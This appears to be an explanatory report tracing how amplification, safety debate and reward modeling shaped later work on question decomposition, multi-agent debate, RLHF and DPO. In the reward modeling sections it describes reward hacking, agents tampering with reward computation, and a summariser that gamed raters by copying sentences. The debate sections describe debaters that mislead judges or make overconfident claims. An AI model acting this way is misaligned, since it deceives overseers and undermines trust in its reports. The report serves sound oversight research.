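Language researchers worked extensively on splitting questions into subquestions, but they made much less use of amplification's later steps of training a model on the combined answer and repeating the cycle.

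### Learning to split a question

*Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, EMNLP 2020) has the clearest link to amplification of the academic papers on decomposition. Ethan Perez had also led the 2019 experiments with quoted sentences. He and his coauthors worked at Facebook AI Research, NYU and University College London. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, such as which of two people is older.

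Earlier systems had learned to split questions from hand-written rules or from examples that people had labelled. To avoid this, Perez and colleagues collected 10.1 million simple questions and 2.4 million hard ones, largely from the web. For each hard question q from HotpotQA, they looked for two simple questions, s₁ and s₂, that maximized

f(q, s₁) + f(q, s₂) − f(s₁, s₂),

where f measures how similar two questions are. The pair should resemble the hard question but not each other. These pairs were often poor, so the team used them only as rough material for a model that learned to turn hard questions into simple ones and back, much as some translation systems learn without matched sentences. An existing question-answering model then answered the two simple questions, and another model used those answers to answer the original one.

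Decomposition raised the F1 score on the standard questions from 77.0 to 80.1. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. On a version with misleading paragraphs designed to defeat shortcuts, the score rose from 65.2 to 76.2. The method did about as well as an earlier one that relied on labelled decompositions and special rules. Stronger models also gained more from decomposition, which is encouraging for amplification because amplification relies on decomposition to stay useful as models improve.

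But the benefit seems to have come mostly from finding the right text. When the final model received the sentences containing the partial answers without the simple questions, it scored 80.2, slightly higher than with both. With the simple questions alone it scored 76.9, no better than without decomposition. So the experiment is good evidence that finding text that answers the simple questions helps, but weaker evidence that a model can answer a hard question by reasoning from the answers to easy ones.

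One published example shows how an error in looking up a fact can make the final answer wrong. Asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, the system looked up both names and found that Morton, a model, was born in 1970 and that Richardson, an English footballer, was born in 1999, so it answered "Annie Morton". If the question meant the American photographer Terry Richardson, born in 1965, this answer is wrong, even though the system compared the two dates correctly. In amplification, the wrong answer would have become a training example.

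Perez and colleagues avoided that risk because HotpotQA has an answer key. They trained the final model on the correct answers, and they never trained the model that handled the simple questions on the hard ones. In the 384 × 19 example, this is like teaching a system to split the product and add up the parts, but showing it the answer, 7,296, during training. They did not repeat the cycle.

Perez and coauthors cite the amplification paper once, in the introduction, for the idea of using good performance on simple questions to help with hard ones. This report counts that as a passing citation, which probably understates the paper's influence on their work. They thank Christiano for his feedback, and Perez had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the safety community.

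### Splitting a question by prompt

By 2022 language models could learn a task from a few examples in the *prompt*, the text a user gives them, without further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. This often failed when the test questions were harder than the examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* by having the model split the question first. They all worked at Google. The paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

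One prompt shows the model how to break a hard problem into easier ones. The model then solves these in order, ending with the original problem, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. For example, if Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, the model first works out that Anna has 7, then uses this to find that they have 12 together.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on joining the last letters of the words in a list, translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions (the SCAN test), and solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

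| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |
| GSM8K, problems with at least five steps | 39.07% | 45.23% |

The large gains were on artificial tasks with an obvious way to split the question. On word problems the overall gain was small, although when Zhou and colleagues wrote the splits by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. Prompts for splitting also did not carry over well to other subjects. For example, a prompt that works for arithmetic doesn't help a model split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

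These results bear directly on the question Christiano and colleagues left open in 2018, whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. People evidently can decompose word problems, and the hard part for the model was finding how to split them. A transit plan is much harder to split, and these results don't show whether anyone could do it.

Zhou and colleagues do not cite the amplification paper. They cite the 2020 paper by Perez and colleagues but distinguish its method from their own, because it needed training and its simple questions did not build on each other. They took the name "least-to-most" from educational psychology, where it describes a way of giving a student gradually more help. Their method looks like a parallel development, influenced at most indirectly by Christiano.

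*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), also at ICLR in 2023, made the splitting more flexible. The team came from the Allen Institute for AI, Stony Brook University and the University of Edinburgh. One prompt writes a sequence of smaller tasks, and a simple program sends each to a component specialized for it, which can be another prompt, a search engine, or a prompt that splits the task further. For 384 × 19, the program could send the easiest products to a calculator and have the others split again.

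A prompt can also call itself. To reverse a long list, the model cuts it in half, reverses each half and joins them in the opposite order. If the halves are still too long, it keeps splitting until each piece has about three items, which it can reverse reliably. This closely resembles the permutation puzzle of 2018, in which 32 steps were split into two groups of 16. But the model does not train on the reversed list, so it has to repeat all the splitting next time.

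Khot and colleagues report better results than chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting on a puzzle about picking letters out of words. Their method did better even when the chain-of-thought examples spelled out the same procedure, so the advantage apparently came from splitting the steps across separate prompts. They also report gains of 14 to 17 points on two sets of mathematics questions, but these came from an extra step that corrected badly formatted answers and had little to do with decomposition.

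Khot and colleagues were especially inspired by Text Modular Networks, an earlier system by Khot and others in which a model learns to generate questions that existing question-answering programs can handle. Their discussion of related work places the method in a long line of modular language systems, including the one by Perez and colleagues, and does not mention amplification. This too looks like parallel development, although at least one member of the team knew some of the literature on supervising AI, which the paper leaves out. Harsh Trivedi, the second author, also co-wrote the NYU debate studies of 2022, which cite the 2018 debate paper.

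### Summarising books and learning from a weaker model

The people who had proposed amplification applied decomposition to a realistic task, but in an industry laboratory. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Leike, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. It learned from people's demonstrations and comparisons of summaries at each stage. People could judge a chapter summary by reading the shorter summaries it came from, without reading the book.

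Unlike the three academic papers, this project used decomposition to help people supervise a model, which was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. It also used real people where the puzzles had used a program. But the model trained on people's judgements at every level, and the finished system still had to work up from passages to the whole book each time, as it did not learn to do the entire process in a single step. The project made substantive use of the ideas behind amplification, though most of the people involved already knew those ideas well.

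In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Burns and colleagues started from the same problem but dropped decomposition. Amplification tries to make the supervisor stronger by giving her helpers, whereas Burns and colleagues left the supervisor weak and asked whether a stronger student could do better than its teacher. They trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the small model taught that 384 × 19 was 7,196, the larger one might still give the correct answer, 7,296, because it had already learned multiplication from other text.

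They measured the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, so PGR is 50%. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the team also rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers. On the task that matters most for training chatbots, predicting which responses people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap.

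Burns and colleagues tested one part of amplification's cycle. On chess puzzles, having a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one, worked better than having the smallest teach the largest directly. They call such bootstrapping a long-standing idea in alignment and credit it partly to other writings by Christiano, without citing the amplification paper there. They cite it elsewhere only as background, although they were working on the same problem at the laboratory where it was written.

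### Why academics made so little direct use of it

One explanation is that Christiano and colleagues gave academics too little to build on. Their results came from five artificial puzzles and their code did not run, though the code was probably a small part of the difficulty. Two people repaired it, one of whom was just getting back into research, and a language researcher would have needed different code anyway. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had published an attempt to use the method on language tasks, and Burns and colleagues still classed the paper as work on toy problems five years after it appeared.

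Researchers' familiarity with decomposition explains the missing citations in the prompting papers better than the state of the code does. Perez and colleagues trace decomposition back to question-answering systems of the early 1970s and to IBM's Watson, and Khot and colleagues had their own earlier system to build on. With so many precedents, researchers did not need to learn from an AI safety paper that they could split a hard question into easy ones.

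The rest of the cycle was much less common in work on language, so familiarity doesn't explain why these researchers left it out. Most likely, they did not need it. HotpotQA, SCAN and GSM8K all come with correct answers, so a researcher who wants a better score has no reason to train a model on answers that nobody has checked. Amplification is for tasks without an answer key, which also makes it difficult to show on a standard test that it works.

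Prompting then removed much of the remaining incentive to do the training, because researchers could get the benefit of splitting questions by giving a model a page of examples. In 2018 the model needed at least 6,000 demonstrations to learn how to split a puzzle, while Zhou and colleagues needed only eight to show a much larger model how to split SCAN commands.

No known paper from 2025 or 2026 both trains a model on answers from its own decompositions and cites the amplification paper. Similar work could easily exist without citing it, since AlphaZero and Expert Iteration already provided the pattern.

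## Multi-agent debate as a way to raise accuracy

Prompting also led to a second kind of debate, *multi-agent debate*, in which several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The aim is a more accurate answer, and usually no weaker judge supervises the models. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviews 141 studies and finds that most use much the same design out of convention, without having systematically compared it with others.

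Du, Li and colleagues presented one of the earliest and most influential versions of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which appeared at ICML in 2024. Four of the five authors were at MIT and the fifth was at Google. They name AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as an inspiration.

### How the agents reach an answer

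Du and colleagues illustrate the method with a math problem in which two copies of ChatGPT work out how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

1. Each copy answers alone. Agent 1 sets up the wrong equation, settles on 40 rubies by trial and error, and answers 225. Agent 2 finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answers 595.
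2. Each copy reads the other's solution and updates its own. Agent 1 accepts that there are 140 rubies but wrongly takes 35 off the emeralds, which gives 175 + 140 + 245 = 560. Agent 2 stays at 595.
3. They exchange solutions again, and agent 1 switches to 595.
4. Both now agree, so 595 is the final answer. If agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides.

The main experiments used three agents and two rounds of debate. They compared this setup with a single agent, a single agent that reviewed its own answer, and, on some tasks, a vote among agents that answered independently.

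| Task | One agent | One agent, with self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 38.8% | not tested | 45.2% |

In some debates, all the agents began with wrong answers but ended with the right one, which a vote on their initial answers could not have produced. In others, they agreed on a wrong answer and confidently defended it. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback, and got better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn.

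The comparison with voting is the weak part of these results. On school mathematics, debate beat voting by four points, but the test had only 100 questions and each score had a margin of error of nearly four points. Debate also used more answers, since two rounds among three agents take at least six, while a vote among them takes three. The researchers left voting out of the factual tasks because answers there are hard to compare, but that reason doesn't apply to multiple-choice exams.

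### Two meanings of debate

In the same month, researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent posted a version of debate that looks more like the 2018 proposal. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) wanted to keep a model from sticking to its first answer when it reviews its own work. One agent answers, a second has instructions to disagree, and a judge decides when to stop and which answer to take. In one example, the agents must work out how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle three times its size. The second agent points out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the tempting answer of three, and the judge correctly picks four. On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate.

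Both methods differ from *safety debate*, the kind that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018.

| | Safety debate | Du and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each debater defends an answer against an opponent | Agents start from their own answers and can change them | One agent answers and the other has to disagree |
| Training | Self-play, in which one side's win is the other's loss | None, only prompts | None, only prompts |
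| Who decides | A person less capable than the debaters | The agents, by agreement or vote | A judge, normally the same model as the debaters |
| Success | Honesty wins, so the judge can trust the verdict | More correct answers than one model gives alone | Better answers than one model gives alone |

Training is probably the most important difference. A debater trained to win may also learn to mislead, whereas copies of ChatGPT told to consider each other's solutions have no incentive to mislead.

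### Debate against a simple vote

A cheap alternative to multi-agent debate is self-consistency, asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) at InstaDeep, an AI company in London, compared debate with such alternatives in *Should we be going MAD?*, presented at ICML in 2024. They mostly used GPT-3.5, and no method was best on all seven of their question sets. On questions from US medical licensing exams, the debate method from MIT and Google scored 64% at its best settings, against 60% for self-consistency. Medprompt, which combines worked examples with a vote and involves no debate, scored 65% and cost less. On a set of difficult questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, a single agent scored 33% and the MIT and Google method scored 27%.

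Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tried five debate methods with four models on nine tests. No method did significantly better than a single chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 model-test combinations. With GPT-4o-mini, the MIT method scored 74.7% on MMLU, compared with 80.7% for chain of thought and 82.1% for self-consistency.

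This comparison is too harsh on debate, because the agents were not told to reason step by step, whereas Du and colleagues had told theirs to. When Zhang and colleagues added that instruction, debate's accuracy on MMLU rose to 84.1%. Across the seven tests where a vote is possible, debate then beat self-consistency on two and lost on five, mostly by about a point or less. The two methods therefore seem to have been roughly equal.

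The clearest evidence for voting comes from *Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They counted the answers that five agents gave before debating. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was 72.1% for one agent, 76.9% for the vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did worse than voting even though it used more computation. On an arithmetic test, the kind of task where Du and colleagues had found debate's largest gain over voting, five copies of Qwen reached 99% by voting but 76% after two rounds of debate.

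Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent believes in the right answer with probability p, as if it had already seen S answers and pS of them were right. It now reads n answers from agents like itself, of which np are right on average. Its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it does not change (such a process is called a martingale). A vote, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68% of the time.

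However, the model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it excludes what debate is supposed to add. If agent 1 in the treasure-chest example changed its mind because agent 2's arithmetic was better, the formula does not describe what happened. The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

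Newer studies mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but a vote among nine independent answers did just as well with the same amount of compute. Tests with different numbers of rounds showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out, and noted that Du and colleagues had not compared methods using equal compute.

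### What the defenders reply

One reply is that debate needs careful tuning. Smit and colleagues told agents to agree a set percentage of the time. At 90%, the method by Liang and colleagues went from worst to best on the medical exams. The result is less impressive because Smit and colleagues chose that setting on a subset of the same questions. On trick arithmetic, more disagreement worked better. Telling agents to agree 90% of the time also removes most of the opposition between them, so this change takes the method further from safety debate.

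Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing different models, since copies of one model tend to have the same knowledge. When agents drew at random on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the MIT method averaged 76.7% over the nine tests, compared with 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama, but GPT-4o-mini with ordinary chain of thought averaged 77.0%. When the mixed agents also reasoned step by step, they beat GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency on six of seven tests, by 1.7 points on average. A vote among answers from both models might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

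Debate sometimes beats voting with the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) used debate to infer product attributes that listings do not state. On this specialised task, with ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate scored 87.9%, about one point above voting at 86.7%.

One defence of debate concerns the debaters' incentives. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked models to find mistakes in other models' work, which is close to what a supervisor would want from debate. They scored each method by F2, which gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. When two models competed to persuade a judge, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model did alone. The debaters misrepresented the task and made overconfident claims. When the models tried to reach a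 consensus instead, the better one tended to give up correct judgments. Chen and colleagues got better results by telling debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and by using software to check their quotations. They report that this also beats voting with the same amount of compute.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a comparison across many tasks, likewise found that cooperative debate does better than adversarial debate. These findings appear to count against safety debate, which is competitive by design, but the competing models in the mistake-finding experiment had no training in debate, and one of the two debaters was also the judge. Chen and colleagues also argue from game theory that competition does not guarantee that the judge learns anything, because in one possible equilibrium the debaters' messages carry no information. That is true, but they rate competitive debate by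 its worst equilibrium and the other kinds by their best, so part of their ranking follows from the definitions. They accept that their result is compatible with the positive trials by Khan and Kenton.

### What the citations carried over

Du and colleagues cite the 2018 debate proposal in their related work section as one of the works most similar to theirs. They describe it as a procedure "to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents", in which the agents take turns to provide proof and humans assess the debate. This description is accurate enough to show that the two methods differ. But Du and colleagues test none of the 2018 claims, including those about whether honesty wins, whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether a judge can follow a debate between more capable models, so the citation is only a passing one.

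Later writers could copy the wording along with the reference. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on recommending things users don't expect, repeats the sentence about accuracy and safety almost word for word. Such a citation is poor evidence that anyone working on recommender systems had read the 2018 paper.

Other prominent papers on multi-agent debate don't cite the proposal. Smit and colleagues omit it, as do Liang and colleagues, who cite Du and colleagues as concurrent work. Zhang and colleagues also omit it, but they cite the 2024 trial by Khan and colleagues as evidence that more persuasive models improve multi-agent debate. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) classifies the same trial as multi-agent debate and credits it with showing that debate can reveal factual errors. Neither description mentions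 that the judges could not read the story, although the trial was designed to test debate under that restriction.

Liang and colleagues came closest to testing a weaker judge, apparently without having safety debate in mind. They used debate to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences, and professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5. With GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge, the average was 3.69. When the much weaker Vicuna-13B judged the same debaters, the average fell to 3.47. Their other results imply averages of about 3.11 for Vicuna alone and 3.42 for GPT-3.5 alone. Debate with the weak judge therefore produced much better translations than Vicuna alone, but hardly better ones than GPT-3.5 alone. The gain over Vicuna seems to have come from the stronger translators, and there is little sign that the debate helped the judge choose between them.

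Multi-agent debate has made the word "debate" familiar to many language researchers, and some of them have come across a citation of the 2018 paper through it. Results from multi-agent debate, including negative ones, are weak evidence about whether that paper's proposal works. A vote improves accuracy when models make different mistakes and the right answer is the most common one. Safety debate is meant for models that may have learned to mislead their supervisor, and five copies of such a model could all give the same false answer.

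## Reward modeling and the spread of RLHF

Reward modeling is the only one of the three 2018 proposals whose basic method became standard in the AI industry. It spread as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but most of that method had been published before the 2018 paper.

### What was already in print

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a NeurIPS paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a neural network to predict the choices and used its predictions as the agent's reward. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without seeing the real score, with 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

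In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their method of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. Those earlier systems handled small problems, usually with hand-chosen features. The 2017 paper's main contribution was making the approach work with deep neural networks.

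Three of the six people who wrote the 2018 paper (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) had also worked on the 2017 one. In 2018, Leike and colleagues added a plan for taking the method much further, with five obstacles to overcome:

- *Amount of feedback:* collecting enough human judgements may cost too much.
- *Feedback distribution:* the reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data.
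- *Reward hacking:* the agent may exploit mistakes in the reward model or tamper with the process that computes the reward.
- *Unacceptable outcomes:* some actions are so harmful that the agent must never try them, even while learning.
- *Reward-result gap:* the agent may behave badly even with the right reward, for instance because its training stopped too early.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also proposed recursive reward modeling, in which each agent helps the user judge the next. One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. The assistants have to cover every aspect of the book, because the writing agent could do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. The recursion is a form of iterated amplification, so it was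 not entirely new either.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLHF for language models usually has three steps. The model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare some of its answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. Suppose an official compares two summaries of a transit plan, and the reward model scores summary *a* at 2 and summary *b* at 1. The predicted probability that she will prefer *a* is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of her actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picks *a* and 1.31 if she picks *b*. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

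In the third step, the language model learns by reinforcement learning to write answers with high scores. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it has seen, so the language model pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here x is the request, y is the answer, ρ is the model before this step, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 20 times as likely under π as under ρ loses 0.3 points.

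### Three papers from OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reward learning to GPT-2, an early language model. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, GPT-2 could continue a story in a more cheerful or more vivid style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. A model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote nonsense such as "easily easily easily!" when there was no penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2.

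Summaries went less well, because the model learned what the raters rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 human judgements, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many raters were simply checking for copying, a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate.

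In another run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The outcome was unacceptable, though harmless in this case, and it shows how quickly a small mistake can make a reward model reinforce bad behaviour.

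A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with the raters and collected comparisons in large batches. People preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. They also measured reward hacking and found that light optimization against a reward model improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. Leike and colleagues had shown the same failure with Atari games.

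The method's commercial value became clear with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, with a ranking of nine providing 36 comparisons. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

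| Paper | Where its method comes from | Why it cites the 2018 reward modeling paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The 2017 paper | Recursive reward modeling needs agents that can communicate with people in language |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues, and a similar study from 2019 | As a reference for "reward learning" |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The 2017 paper, and the two papers above | For its definition of alignment, for the aim of finding methods that scale, and because RLHF could be a building block for the recursion |

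None of the three papers tests anything that was new in the 2018 paper, so their citations of it are passing ones. The last does adopt its definition of alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. Stiennon and colleagues cite the amplification paper instead when they suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, and they trace their reward model to "learning to rank", older research on ordering search results. All three papers came from OpenAI. Christiano worked on each of them, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, was one of the two team leads for InstructGPT.

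### What happened to the recursion

Researchers continued to improve the single-step method. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both the 2017 and the 2018 paper, as well as PEBBLE and SURF, two methods designed to need less feedback. The amount of feedback needed is the first obstacle on the 2018 list, but saving human time was already a stated goal in 2017, so this work could easily have developed without the 2018 paper.

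The closest tests of the recursion come from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders, who had earlier repaired the amplification code, worked with Leike and others on a model that writes criticisms of answers. People who saw the model's criticisms found more flaws, both minor and serious, with the largest increase in minor ones, and rated the answers lower. They took about as long as people without help, and edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. The raters came from the same group that had supplied the critic's training data, so the model was partly helping them do a familiar job more carefully.

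This experiment covered only the first part of the recursion, an assistant that helps a person to judge.

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described a later attempt with computer code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs, and a critic model learned from human feedback to point them out. It missed fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. In a harder test, people had to judge whether programs worked but could not run them. They did slightly better on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

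He also reported a way to make answers easier to judge without an assistant. One model learned to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small checking model, while another learned to give convincing wrong solutions. As training went on, people judged the solutions faster and more accurately. Their accuracy fell when the model was instead trained in the ordinary way, for correct answers. However, the model that wrote solutions that were easy to check solved fewer problems than it could have.

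Leike's talk suggests why so few people worked on the recursion. He said that in 2024 people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, so a company that wanted a better chatbot did not yet need assistants for its raters. He did not expect this to last. In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, large models had predicted human preferences little better than the small models that taught them. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will fail once models surpass their raters, but warned that human raters differ from small models.

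A similar recursion appears in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), in which a single model learns to split a task, delegate the parts to copies of itself and grade the results. But the grading criteria, which the model writes itself, are trained against verified outcomes, and the agents are not meant to strengthen a user's judgement. The paper names another 2026 method, Recursive Agent Optimization, as its closest predecessor, so the similarity may well have arisen independently.

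No known paper from 2025 or 2026 carries out the full recursion, though companies may have tried it without publishing. On the public evidence, university researchers and most industry researchers adopted the single step but not the recursion.

### What critics objected to

Once RLHF was in widely used products, it attracted more criticism. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick trace the method to several traditions, including utility theory and control theory. They argue that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of things, and that RLHF moves from one to another without much justification. They also complain that developers publish too little about their reward models.

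The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. This challenges the assumption by Leike and colleagues that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. A defender could reply that the scores predict people's choices fairly well. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of raters they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time, while the main group of raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. But predicting choices well doesn't show that the scores are a good thing to maximise.

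For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model will score short answers ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. With the penalty for drifting, the best possible policy, as Ziegler and colleagues write it, is

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

If the model started out giving short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, short answers become about 58 times as likely as long ones. The model then gives short answers 98% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer them and the reward model represents that split perfectly.

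The 2018 paper had set such conflicts aside as part of the "preference payload". Ouyang and colleagues returned to them when discussing whose preferences InstructGPT follows. They list their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the instructions, and the company's customers. They don't claim that these are the right people, and suggest that different groups could have models with different values. That would help when people disagree about how long answers should be, but less when they have to share one outcome, such as a city's transit plan.

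Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote the broadest critique, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It groups problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the trained policy, and separates those that better engineering could solve from those that RLHF cannot fully solve. Many of them are also on the 2018 list, including costly feedback, reward models that fail in new situations, and agents that exploit those models. David Krueger coauthored both papers.

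The two papers disagree about how serious reward hacking is. Leike and colleagues thought that a better reward model could in principle prevent an agent from exploiting it, though they doubted whether this would work in practice. Casper and colleagues treat reward hacking as a fundamental problem, because any learned reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. They also treat people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. The 2018 paper proposed recursive reward modeling to address that inability, but the method has hardly been tested, so neither side has much evidence. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards and requiring developers to disclose how they use it.

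Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences represent human values poorly, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. An assistant to a transit official would then have to meet the standards of a good public planner, even if the official preferred a plan that made her look good. Leike and colleagues had described their approach as agnostic about ethics, provided that people could supply enough feedback, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that choosing to maximise a user's preferences is already an ethical position.

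A defender of reward modeling can answer that raters don't have to report their personal tastes. OpenAI's contractors followed written instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harm, which are already something like standards for an assistant. A reward model could learn negotiated standards from feedback in the same way. That seems a good reply about the technique, but it leaves open who writes the instructions, and OpenAI wrote them for InstructGPT.

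### Training without a separate reward model

In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford found a way to skip the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the score of an answer is

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the request. If both answers respond to the same request, c(x) cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves

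P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln[π(a | x)/ρ(a | x)] − β ln[π(b | x)/ρ(b | x)]).

The formula now uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the formula predicts that people prefer a to b two-thirds of the time. Developers can train directly on human comparisons, much as in ordinary supervised learning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

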